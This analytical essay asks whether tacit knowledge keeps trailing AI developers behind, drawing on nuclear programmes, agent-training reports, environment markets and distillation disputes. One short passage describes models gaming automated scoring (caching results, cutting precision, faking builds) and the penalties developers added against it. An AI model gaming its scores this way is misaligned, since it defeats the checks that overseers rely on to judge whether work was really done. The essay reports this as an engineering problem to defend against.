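The slowdown among later programmes is probably real, even though their average is unreliable because it rests on South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea, and South Africa was fairly quick. The average leaves out unfinished and abandoned projects, which makes the later programmes look faster than they were. Averages of completed lags make AI followers look faster for the same reason.

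Missing knowledge doesn't easily explain why later states struggled to build nuclear weapons. More information was public in 1980 than in 1945, and most of these states had run at least a research reactor for years before starting their weapons programs. Hymans blames management. He argues that scientists and engineers do careful work when their leaders respect their professional standards, and that leaders in states with weak institutions tend to interfere. Foreign Policy In Focus' *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen* quotes him as saying that rulers who appealed to scientists' greed and fear alienated them.

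Hymans contrasts China with Yugoslavia, which never got a bomb although Tito ordered one after India's 1974 test. A review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) describes how Nie Rongzhen, who ran the Chinese programme, was free to make good use of the scientists' nationalism and professionalism. The review says that China succeeded after about half a decade, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi count nine years. The two counts presumably start from different dates, which is a reason not to read much into gaps of a few years between countries.

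Not everyone accepts that management is the main cause. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a discussion of Hymans's book, Gaurav Kampani was not convinced that the evidence shows meddling leaders caused the failures, and Matthew Fuhrmann wanted more attention to other explanations. Other possible explanations include the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, and the pressure from allies or military attack that some later programmes faced. Hymans considers such factors useful but insufficient.

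Iraq's nuclear program shows how hard it is to separate the causes of failure. It began in the mid-1970s with a lot of money, bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies, and collected the public literature thoroughly, but still had no bomb by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi stress the shortage of skilled people and treat the case as evidence that buying equipment doesn't remove the need for tacit knowledge. Hymans attributes the failure to bad management. Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which forced the program onto a harder route to fissile material.

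Dennis, writing in a CIA journal, focuses more on what analysts should look for than on which cause is largest. A programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but it won't necessarily stop. Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" and thinks its main value is that it gives other governments time. To estimate how much time they have, those governments need to know what a country's engineers can do, not just what equipment it has. Dennis thinks that intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq partly because they expected it to start where other countries had left off, when it was repeating a wartime American method. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan reportedly promised Libya an entire weapons complex, but it's unclear who in Libya could have run it. By contrast, reports that Iran had brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist suggested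 that it was trying to acquire skills as well as hardware.

### Tacit knowledge, material or will

The table of dates shows roughly how much of the delay each explanation can account for. France tested its first bomb 15 years after the United States, but had worked on it for only five years. India tested its first 29 years after the United States, following about ten years of work. For both countries, most of the delay came before the programme started, when they had not decided to build a bomb or did not think they could. Missing tacit knowledge can explain at most the years of work, unless a country also delayed starting because it expected the work to be difficult.

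Much of the work went into making fissile material. The workforce building the American plutonium reactors peaked at 45,000, compared with about 3,000 technical staff at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can tell how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start. The scarcity of material is also partly a matter of tacit knowledge, because running the plants that make it takes skill.

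Livermore and Pakistan are the only cases here in which a programme may have had both a written design and the material. They suggest that inexperience caused a delay of a few years, though both cases are doubtful for the reasons given above. They still support a modest form of premise 2. A lack of tacit knowledge probably added years of work to nuclear programmes, but there is little sign that it could stop a well-run and determined state. Weak organisation, lack of will and outside pressure better explain the longest delays and the outright failures.

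### Where the comparison with AI fails

Someone who steals a bomb design still needs the material, factories and people to build it, whereas a copy of a model's weights works at once. MacKenzie and Spinardi contrast tacit knowledge, which each group has to recreate, with a computer program, which is much easier to copy than to write. The nuclear cases are therefore some evidence about how long it takes to build an equal model, but very little about how fast an existing one can spread. AI's nearest equivalent to fissile material is chips, which are ordinary commercial goods with many other uses.

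Feedback is also much easier to get in AI. Nuclear tests were rare, expensive and politically sensitive, and they destroyed any instrument placed close to the explosion. American designers still devoted 10–30% of their tests to understanding their own models rather than trying out a weapon. They relied on judgement largely because they couldn't check it often. AI developers can run many small experiments that give results within hours or days, record what happened at each step, and repeat an experiment with one thing changed. Full-scale training runs are slower and far more expensive, so judgement still matters there, but a follower should be able to develop it much faster than a weapons designer, who needed a ten-year apprenticeship.

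Kemp's argument depends on followers improving while the target stays fixed, as it does for an atomic bomb of the 1945 type. The AI frontier keeps moving, and this difference favours the leaders. A follower may learn to build last year's agent quite easily and still be just as far behind.

The slow nuclear programmes of recent decades are a poor model for AI companies now behind the frontier. Chase infers from Hymans's work that developed states with institutions that can manage large technical projects, such as South Korea or Japan, would be the most likely to get the bomb quickly. Companies like Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have repeatedly produced models within months of the frontier, have more in common with those countries than with Libya or Iraq.

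## What building an agent takes, and how much of it is unpublished

Premise 3 was that agentic capability depends on tacit knowledge more than narrow skill does. Developers of open-weight models publish technical reports, so we can check what a follower could learn by reading about each part of an agentic model. Knowledge missing from a report may be secret or tacit, or the developer may not have thought it worth writing down.

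### The parts of an agent

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese developer MiniMax, describes an agent's work as a loop. At step t, the model sees a state sₜ, which contains its instructions, the conversation so far and whatever its tools have returned. It produces an action aₜ, such as a command to run a program. The environment carries out the action and returns an observation oₜ. The next state is

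sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

where f is the rule that updates what the model sees. An exam question takes one pass through this loop. On a long task, a mistake at step 5 changes everything the model sees from step 6 onwards, so a developer can't prepare all the training material in advance. The model has to practise in a setting that responds to it.

| Part | What goes in | What comes out | What commonly goes wrong |
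|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Trillions of tokens of text and code | A model that predicts text but is not yet a reliable agent | Training becomes unstable |
| Training environments | Copies of software or websites, and tasks to do in them | Settings where a model can practise | Tasks are impossible or unlike real work |
| Automatic scoring | A finished attempt | A score | The model gets a high score without doing the task |
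| Training system | All of the above, and many chips | A model that has learned from its attempts | Slow attempts hold up the others, and environments crash |
| Harness | The trained model, tools and a request | Actions in the real world | The model loses track of earlier steps |
| Diagnosis | Records of failed attempts | Changes to any other part | Different causes produce the same symptom |

### The base model

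Developers describe the base model in great detail. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained a model with a trillion weights on 15.5 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also gives the number of layers, the learning rates and the steps by which training moved to longer texts. It is much vaguer about data. It names the main kinds of text, such as web pages, code and scientific papers, and mentions adding agentic data partway through, but doesn't give their proportions. DeepSeek's engineers could presumably look up the proportions, so these are secret knowledge, while a sense of which mixture to try next may be tacit.

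DeepSeek's account of unstable training comes closer to the laser builders' experience. The model's error kept jumping, and going back to an earlier saved version helped only for a while. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the layers that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, and found two fixes. One chooses the sub-networks using slightly older weights, and the other caps the extreme values. DeepSeek admits it doesn't fully understand why either works.

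It published both fixes anyway, and a follower can also use them without understanding them. Moonshot had already trained Kimi K2 without any such jumps, which it credits to a technique of its own that it also published.

### Environments and scoring

The methods for making coding environments are largely public. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the largely automated process behind SWE-rebench, a public set of coding tasks. The process began with 450,000 proposed changes to software on GitHub and kept those that solved a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model then worked out how to install each program. A task counted as valid only if at least one test failed before the change and every test that had failed passed after it. Fewer than 5% of the proposed changes survived, leaving 21,336 tasks. That is close to the 24,667 coding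 tasks from GitHub that DeepSeek used to train V3.2.

Another public method creates tasks by planting bugs in working software. A developer with access to private code could use both methods on it. Kourabi and Patel think failed start-ups are finding buyers purely for their code. A developer with such code would have better raw material than its rivals but would not need any special skill.

Building an agent for work outside coding requires experts in the field, such as accountants, doctors and lawyers, to write the tasks, expected solutions and marking criteria. Much of what they contribute is tacit knowledge of their profession. A follower can hire its own experts, so this knowledge gives the leading labs little lasting advantage.

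No simple test can score a presentation the way tests can score a repaired program. For tasks like this, developers used to collect many human judgements and train a separate model to imitate them. DeepSeek now gives V4 written criteria and has it judge attempts itself, while also training it to judge better. DeepSeek reports that this takes only a small set of human annotations. Other developers can copy this method, but they still have to write good criteria.

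Models also learn to cheat. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an analysis of Moonshot's report and code, describes some of the defences. When the task is to make chip software faster, the scoring penalises a model for storing earlier results or reducing numerical precision. A web project gets zero if it doesn't build or if the model has faked the result. Developers probably wrote many of these rules after seeing models try the tricks. Publishing the rules saves followers some of those failures, but a new kind of task will bring new tricks. This is one of the better arguments that building agents depends on accumulated experience.

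### Running long trial-and-error training

For trial-and-error training, V4 uses GRPO, an algorithm from DeepSeek's earlier papers, with settings close to those it had used before. The model attempts each task several times. In its standard form, GRPO gives each attempt a value of

A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is the attempt's score and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group of attempts. Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely. If every attempt gets the same score, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the task.

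This makes long tasks harder to learn from. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, each with probability p of success. The chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

For a mathematics problem that the model solves half the time, this is 99%. Suppose instead that a task has 100 steps, the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single mistake makes the attempt fail. The model succeeds on only 0.6% of attempts, and it learns something from a group of eight less than 5% of the time. Each attempt also costs far more. Developers can start with easier tasks or give credit for partial progress, as Kourabi and Patel note for long scientific experiments, but they have to decide which steps deserve credit.

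Long attempts also vary widely in length, so chips can sit idle while the slowest attempts finish. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the company developed asynchronous training for long tasks, in which different parts of the process don't wait for each other. The company's earlier model, GLM-4.5, had learned by a simpler method that relied on final outcomes and the model's own outputs. For Kimi K3, Moonshot paused unfinished attempts and resumed them in the next round.

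Each attempt runs in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes to train and evaluate Kimi K3, from about 1.5 million different starting images. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a system that runs tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. Moonshot found that aggressive agents crashed or froze the lightweight containers that developers often use, so it switched to full virtual machines. A sandbox can spend 98% of its life waiting for the model's next action. Moonshot's system therefore saves the sandbox in 133 milliseconds, frees its processor and memory, and restores it in 49 milliseconds when the model is ready.

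A follower reading only about the finished model would have had to discover these problems for itself. But on 27 July 2026, Moonshot released the sandbox system, AgentENV, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it (Open Source For You, *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A follower that downloads AgentENV can use what Moonshot learned from crashing containers without repeating the experience, much as a lab could buy a TEA laser instead of building one.

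DeepSeek, Kuaishou and Moonshot each train separate specialist models, then train a single model to learn from all of them. DeepSeek's specialists cover areas such as mathematics, coding and agentic work. Kuaishou uses five specialists and Moonshot uses nine. All three companies described this method in reports between March and July 2026. They may have copied each other or arrived at it independently, but either way the method did not stay with one developer for long.

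Training after the base model didn't always take much compute either. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was using about 5% as much compute for all of this training as for the base model. They put the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at under 5%. These estimates are old, and the figures have probably risen. OpenAI seems to have shifted its focus to this training earlier. According to Kourabi and Patel, it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, so later training produced most of its progress for 18 months.

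### The harness and the diagnosis of failures

Followers can learn a lot about harnesses by using them. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a modular harness that can imitate several others, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so that the model gets used to different tools and instructions. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page states which harness produced some of the scores. For one coding test, Moonshot used its own harness but also reported the model's score of 67.3 in a simple public one, which helps outsiders check how much the model depends on Moonshot's software.

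Developers are also training models to do some of the harness's work. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that splits a complex task into parts and has several agents work on them at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count harnesses among the algorithmic insights that are fairly cheap and simple to use, and warn that small teams could use them to get more out of public models. Cloutier and colleagues may be right that Anthropic's long work on its harness made its agent better, but others can imitate that advantage.

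Diagnosing failures is the hardest part to learn from a report. If an agent keeps failing at long tasks, the cause might be a gap in the base model, an impossible task, a bad scoring rule, a broken sandbox or a harness that drops something the model needs. As with the sapphire measurements, one large fault can hide the effect of fixing another. The reports describe fixes that worked, and occasionally one that didn't, such as DeepSeek's attempts to go back to earlier saved versions, but they give much less detail on how the engineers recognised the cause.

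This skill is probably largely tacit. But AI experiments are easy to record and repeat, so poor diagnosis is more likely to waste a follower's compute than to stop the follower altogether.

### What the reports leave out

Published code can omit parts needed to train a model. AgentENV contains no code for the trial-and-error learning itself. Moonshot also released software for Kimi K3's new attention mechanism, but left out the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights during training. These omissions are secrets, since Moonshot has the missing code.

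The American company Prime Intellect discloses more. Its *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* presents the full recipe for the later stages of training, which started from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air base model, along with the training software and a public hub for sharing environments. A follower can combine such releases, taking a base model from one developer, sandboxes from another and training software from a third. It still has to make them work together, and this may be where it most needs its own experience.

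### The market for training environments

Followers can also buy training environments that nobody publishes. By January 2026, more than 35 companies were selling them, according to Kourabi and Patel. A copy of a website often cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. At that price, 300 would cost $6 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. A developer can reuse an environment to train later models and add records of past attempts to those models' training data.

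Many sellers work under exclusive contracts, which keep their environments secret. Anthropic is often a new seller's first customer and sometimes advises sellers on building environments, so its suppliers probably learn some of its know-how. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic wants many sellers to compete so that prices fall, which could also make environments cheaper for everyone else.

Some of the followers already buy in this market. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge AI sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments accounts for much of the improvement in Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Chinese investors are trying to set up cheaper local suppliers. These claims rest partly on the analysts' inferences or unnamed contacts, but they fit Lambert's observation that followers buy older environments at a discount.

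Sellers are also trying to automate the work. Patronus AI raised $50 million in June 2026 to simulate worlds for training agents, according to a company announcement cited in *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models can simulate environments in text. If a model can simulate the software that an agent uses, developers will need fewer hand-built copies, though someone will still have to check that the simulation behaves like the real software.

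### Data from users

Records of how people use an agent are harder to buy. They show which tasks people want done and where the agent goes wrong. Kourabi and Patel say this data let Cursor and Windsurf, which make coding tools, train competitive models without a leading lab's resources. Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its document and spreadsheet software, but Kourabi and Patel think internal politics has kept it from making full use of this.

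A company gets usage data by having users, so this advantage comes from market position and requires no special skill. Open-weight developers are at a disadvantage because they normally get no usage data when customers run a model on their own machines.

The leading providers also can't freely use all the customer data they see. Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, note that the major providers promise not to train on business customers' data. They consider these promises vague and think a provider might still use the data in other ways, such as designing tests. They add that the knowledge needed to compete with a customer may be tacit and impossible to piece together from what the customer types. For example, a provider could have millions of records of lawyers using its agent and still not know why a good lawyer rejected a draft.

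### A compact idea and a large system

RAND's report describes algorithmic insights by six properties. The first four affect how easily an insight leaks, and the last two affect how much it is worth to someone else. The table applies them to two examples. The first is the idea behind OpenAI's o1, which was to train a model by trial and error to reason at length before answering. The second is Moonshot's system for training agents in sandboxes. The entries are rough judgements and do not come from RAND.

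| Property | What it means | Training a model to reason | Moonshot's sandbox training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How complex the insight is | A few sentences convey the main idea | Several large programs that have to work together |
| Access | How many people need to know it | At first, a small research team | Many engineers who build and run the system |
| Medium | Where it exists | Mainly in people's heads, documents and code | Code, machine settings and the habits of its operators |
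| Observability | Whether outsiders can detect it | Easily, once the model is on sale | Hardly at all from the finished model |
| Transferability | Whether it works elsewhere | Yes, for many models and tasks | Partly, since some settings suit only Moonshot's machines |
| Shelf life | How long it stays valuable | About ten months in secret, then about four until R1 | Unknown, because Moonshot soon released part of it |

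The large system is harder to steal or memorise. But a follower doesn't need an exact copy, because any reliable way to run many sandboxes would work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

The o1 example also shows how much secrecy can matter for narrow skills. The approach existed by November 2023, according to a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI therefore had a version of it at least 14 months before R1 came out, but the lag is usually measured from the release of o1-preview, only four months before R1.

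### Craft or little secret sauce

People have argued for years about how much leading developers know that others don't. *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024) gave an early argument that practical know-how matters. Shawn Wang, one of the podcast's hosts, said that training very large models depended on "hard-won expertise" in running clusters of chips, often specific to one company's machines. Even a spy who took GPT-4's weights and read OpenAI's emails would miss some of it. Co-host Alessio Fanelli compared this to Soviet chipmaking, where engineers could copy a product but not the process behind it, and so soon fell behind again.

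Fanelli also pointed out that Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI but hadn't yet matched GPT-4. This is good evidence that people who move between labs don't transfer everything at once, but Anthropic later became one of the leaders, so it is weak evidence of a lasting barrier. Wang also thought the gap between open and closed models was widening, but Meta's Llama 3.1-405B briefly matched the best closed model that same year.

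The Redwood Research post *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* takes nearly the opposite view. In it, Buck estimates that access to a leading company's private information is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff gave a similar median answer when Buck asked them. Buck doesn't think the companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind despite less compute and worse data.

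This estimate is less relevant to premise 3 than it looks. Buck was asking which information would help make AI safe, and considers technical advances the least important kind for that purpose. Buck already hears a lot from people in the industry, so an ordinary outsider would gain more. The estimate is also about information that someone can read or hear, so it is weak evidence about skills that take practice.

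Buck also qualifies the main argument, saying that open developers probably used a lot of distillation, so their models' scores make their methods look closer to the frontier than they are. US agencies report, for instance, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026).

Models that get good results with simple training are better evidence against the craft position. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a small model that learned from 6.33 billion tokens of examples, with no trial-and-error training afterwards. It had the highest average score on four agentic tests of the models compared, although most of the others had much fuller training. The paper doesn't present this as a like-for-like comparison, and a good set of examples can contain the results of someone else's craft. Still, a developer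 that has the examples may be able to skip much of the difficult engineering.

The number of capable teams is also evidence that building agents is not a rare skill. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on another open model, which beat GPT-5.6 Terra on a test of tool use, though OpenAI's model was not running at its maximum effort. A large model also doesn't necessarily require a large team. Baek, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A.X K2 Technical Report*, credit 40 people with engineering a South Korean model that had government support. More of them worked on data than on the model itself.

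The craft position seems right that it takes experience to design scores that models can't cheat and to find out why long runs fail. But enough companies now have some of that experience that a follower can gain it without a leading lab's help. The craft position would be stronger if companies with plenty of compute and access to the published tools kept failing to train good agents.

### Compared with competition mathematics

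Premise 3 also depends on how little tacit knowledge a narrow skill needs. Competition mathematics is a good comparison because software can check the final answer. The model needs no sandbox and little or no harness. Developers started trial-and-error training with mathematics because it was easy to grade. RAND's report cites a 2021 paper on training a model to check solutions to mathematics problems. When developers trained today's agents, they could draw on several years of published work on mathematics.

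But the two kinds of training have a lot in common. DeepSeek trains its mathematics and agent specialists in the same two stages with the same algorithm. Agents mainly need extra work on environments, scoring and sandboxes, much of which developers have published or can buy. Their failures also take more work to diagnose, because a failed attempt may contain hundreds of actions instead of one wrong answer. Premise 3 is therefore probably true, but the difference in tacit knowledge looks modest.

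Even that difference doesn't reliably make followers weaker at agentic work. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot concedes that its model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But by its own figures, Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an agentic test, against 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long coding tasks, it scored 42% against Fable 5's 35%. Its clearest weakness was on two tests of research-level reasoning, where it was far behind the American models. Distillation or a focus on popular agentic tests may explain some of this pattern.

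DeepSeek's assessment of V4-Pro shows no clear difference either. DeepSeek estimates that the model is about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. In its internal tests of agentic work, the model ranked just below Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

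## How know-how leaves the leading labs

Premise 4 also requires that followers have no way to acquire or do without the knowledge they lack. They can already download training software and buy environments. They can also read what others publish, work out a method after seeing that it succeeds, hire people who have used it, train on a leader's outputs, or have an AI agent do some of the engineering. Any of these counts against the argument only if it helps followers gain agentic capability as well as narrow skill, and much of the evidence is about narrow skill.

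### Publication and rediscovery

The companies that publish the most about training agents are behind the leading labs. For example, according to Interconnects' summary of Z.ai's GLM-5 paper, Z.ai trained its base model on examples to imitate, then by trial and error, first on reasoning, then on agentic work, and finally on general tasks. Moonshot instead trained Kimi K2.5 on text examples, then on coding, vision, reasoning and agentic tasks in a single stage. If both orders work, a newcomer probably doesn't need to find one exact recipe.

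Publication therefore spreads agentic methods well among followers but does less to bring them out of the leading labs. The leaders can also read followers' papers. Epoch AI argues that, in general, the companies with the most compute can copy open developers at least as easily as open developers can copy them, so shared methods needn't narrow the gap.

When a leading lab keeps a method secret, followers can still try to rediscover it, and knowing that it works helps them a lot. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small team of academics had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not the exact architecture or training techniques, which DeepMind published only on the day the team's paper came out. RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks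 on 64 chips. On a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, it scored about 80%, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. The unpublished details may explain the gap, but so may compute, since Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much.

Reasoning models spread faster. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview after 4.3 months, and other developers followed within months, some with several times less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

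Even a developer that knows exactly what to do needs time to train a model. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a new training run might last. If R1 had needed such a run after o1-preview appeared, DeepSeek would have had less than six weeks to work out the method, so a lack of tacit knowledge could have delayed it only briefly. OpenAI had a version of the method about ten months before it showed anyone the result, so secrecy seems to have protected it for longer than the difficulty of the method did.

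Neither case involves long agentic work. A program's prediction of a protein's shape can be checked against the real shape, and o1-preview showed its ability on short questions. A finished agent probably reveals less about how its developer made it. When Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network, rivals learned that a model could do it, but not which practice tasks it had learned from. Still, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the same network about three months later, a shorter gap than the one between o1-preview and R1. Moonshot may have used American models' outputs, so it might not have rediscovered the method entirely on its own.

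Epoch AI doubts that any of this is enough to make up for a large shortage of compute. It cites an economics paper which found that a firm's market value grows by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI acknowledges that market value is a poor proxy for AI capability, but the result suggests that knowledge from other firms supplements a firm's own research but doesn't replace it.

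### People who change employers

If the missing knowledge is tacit, hiring people who have it should be the best way to get it. Physicists learned to build lasers and measure sapphire from people who had already done it. An engineer who spent two years learning why long training runs fail keeps that experience after changing jobs, even if they take no documents.

Some people move from the leading labs to developers with less compute. Epoch AI cites moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but doesn't say whether those people had worked on agents. Mistral Large 3 scored zero on Surge AI's office tasks, so hiring former OpenAI staff evidently doesn't guarantee a good agent. Anthropic's founders built a leading lab after leaving OpenAI, but Anthropic also had far more compute than most followers.

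Researchers also move to the leading labs, which can pay more. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The job market may therefore bring more know-how into the leading labs than it takes out.

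A follower can gain know-how even if more people leave it than join. In the laser study, one person who had worked elsewhere for a while could be enough to pass on the skill. One experienced engineer might similarly save an AI team months of failed runs, but Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much difference such hires make.

Employers can protect their documents better than their staff's experience. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. A court can deal with copied files, but it is much harder to show that an engineer recognised a failing run because of experience from a previous job. This also makes hiring the hardest route to measure, and general figures on salaries and migration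 are weak evidence about agents in particular.

### The accusations of distillation

Distillation is the most disputed route. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the term originally meant training a model to match a stronger model's probabilities for every possible next token. It now also covers training on just the text the stronger model writes. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, and about how much of the followers' progress distillation explains.

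In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 accounts, to improve their own models. It also listed what each developer wanted from Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against written criteria, and politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions |
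| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, operating a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, and using and coordinating tools |

Anthropic says all three campaigns, by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, sought agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. Its list for DeepSeek doesn't mention agents, but Moonshot and MiniMax account for about 99% of the exchanges. If Anthropic is right, these labs thought a leading lab's outputs were worth collecting for agentic work, not just for exam questions. That doesn't show how much the outputs improved their agents.

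The dispute became more heated after Moonshot released Kimi K3. On 22 July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into Kimi K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether the timing made this possible. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also reports that some researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some of them pointed instead to the model's technical innovations.

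Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, joked that the company must have set a Guinness world record by releasing Kimi K3 only 15 days after Fable 5. Xia's post, quoted in 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, counts from 1 July, but Fable 5 first launched on 9 June, about five weeks before Kimi K3. That is still very little time to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch. It might be long enough to use some Fable 5 outputs in the last stages of training, and Moonshot could have used older Claude models before that. Fable 5 is therefore unlikely to explain most of Kimi K3's capabilities, but the dates don't show whether distillation played a part.

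In the Chinese news report *Kimi K3火了*, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, more directly denies that Kimi K3 is a distilled copy of an existing model and credits its performance to original changes in architecture. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, partly agrees. He thinks the model is too good for distillation to explain, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. His view carries some weight because a rival would normally have more to gain from the opposite view.

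US security agencies went much further in September, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six companies. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. Two days later, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distilling its models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the total it had reported in February. OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation at the end of the month, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI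 accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

China's commerce ministry rejected the American government's claims as groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a common practice and adds that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. 林 (2026) reports in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that Moonshot declined Bloomberg's request for comment on Anthropic's September report and that DeepSeek had not replied.

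Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence, and repeated accusations from different companies and agencies make it likely that large-scale distillation took place. There is much weaker evidence that distillation is the core of the followers' strategy. The number of exchanges indicates how much text a developer could have collected, but doesn't measure how much its model improved. As a competitor, Anthropic also has an interest in making the effect of distillation look large, and it argues that these companies' reliance on American models strengthens the case for export controls.

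### How much distillation can carry

Epoch AI tried to estimate the benefit of distillation using public experiments, including DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. To reach a given score, the distilled models needed several times less base-model compute on GPQA Diamond's science questions and orders of magnitude less on MATH, a set of competition problems.

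Distilled models also lose some skills faster than others as they get smaller. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a science test. Its smallest distilled version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond. Someone who tested it on mathematics alone would badly overestimate how much it had learned. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, makes a similar point by comparing distillation to schools that teach pupils to pass tests. Neaher credits most of Kimi K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources.

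Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability severalfold. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit. The other evidence is OpenAI's "mini" models, which plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

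The amount of text matters too. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distil R1, more than five times the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to the company. Those exchanges can hardly explain much of DeepSeek's progress unless they were unusually valuable. But Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, and Nathan Lambert thinks that amount could meaningfully improve the later stages of training.

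None of these estimates covers long agentic tasks, where there is reason to expect a smaller gain. Lambert points out that a model that has to reason in many different environments usually needs its own large-scale trial-and-error training. A teacher's records mostly cover situations that a strong model gets into, but a weaker student makes different mistakes and then has to continue from situations it has never seen.

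Suppose a student has a small chance ε of slipping at each of T steps. If it can recover at once, it wastes about εT steps on average. If it never recovers, every later step is wasted too, and the average loss is about

εT² / 2

If ε is 0.1%, a student that never recovers loses about 0.05 steps on a 10-step task and about 5 on a 100-step task, roughly a hundred times as many. For a student that recovers, the loss grows only tenfold, from 0.01 steps to 0.1. Trial and error gives a model practice at recovering from its own mistakes, but training on somebody else's successful runs mostly does not.

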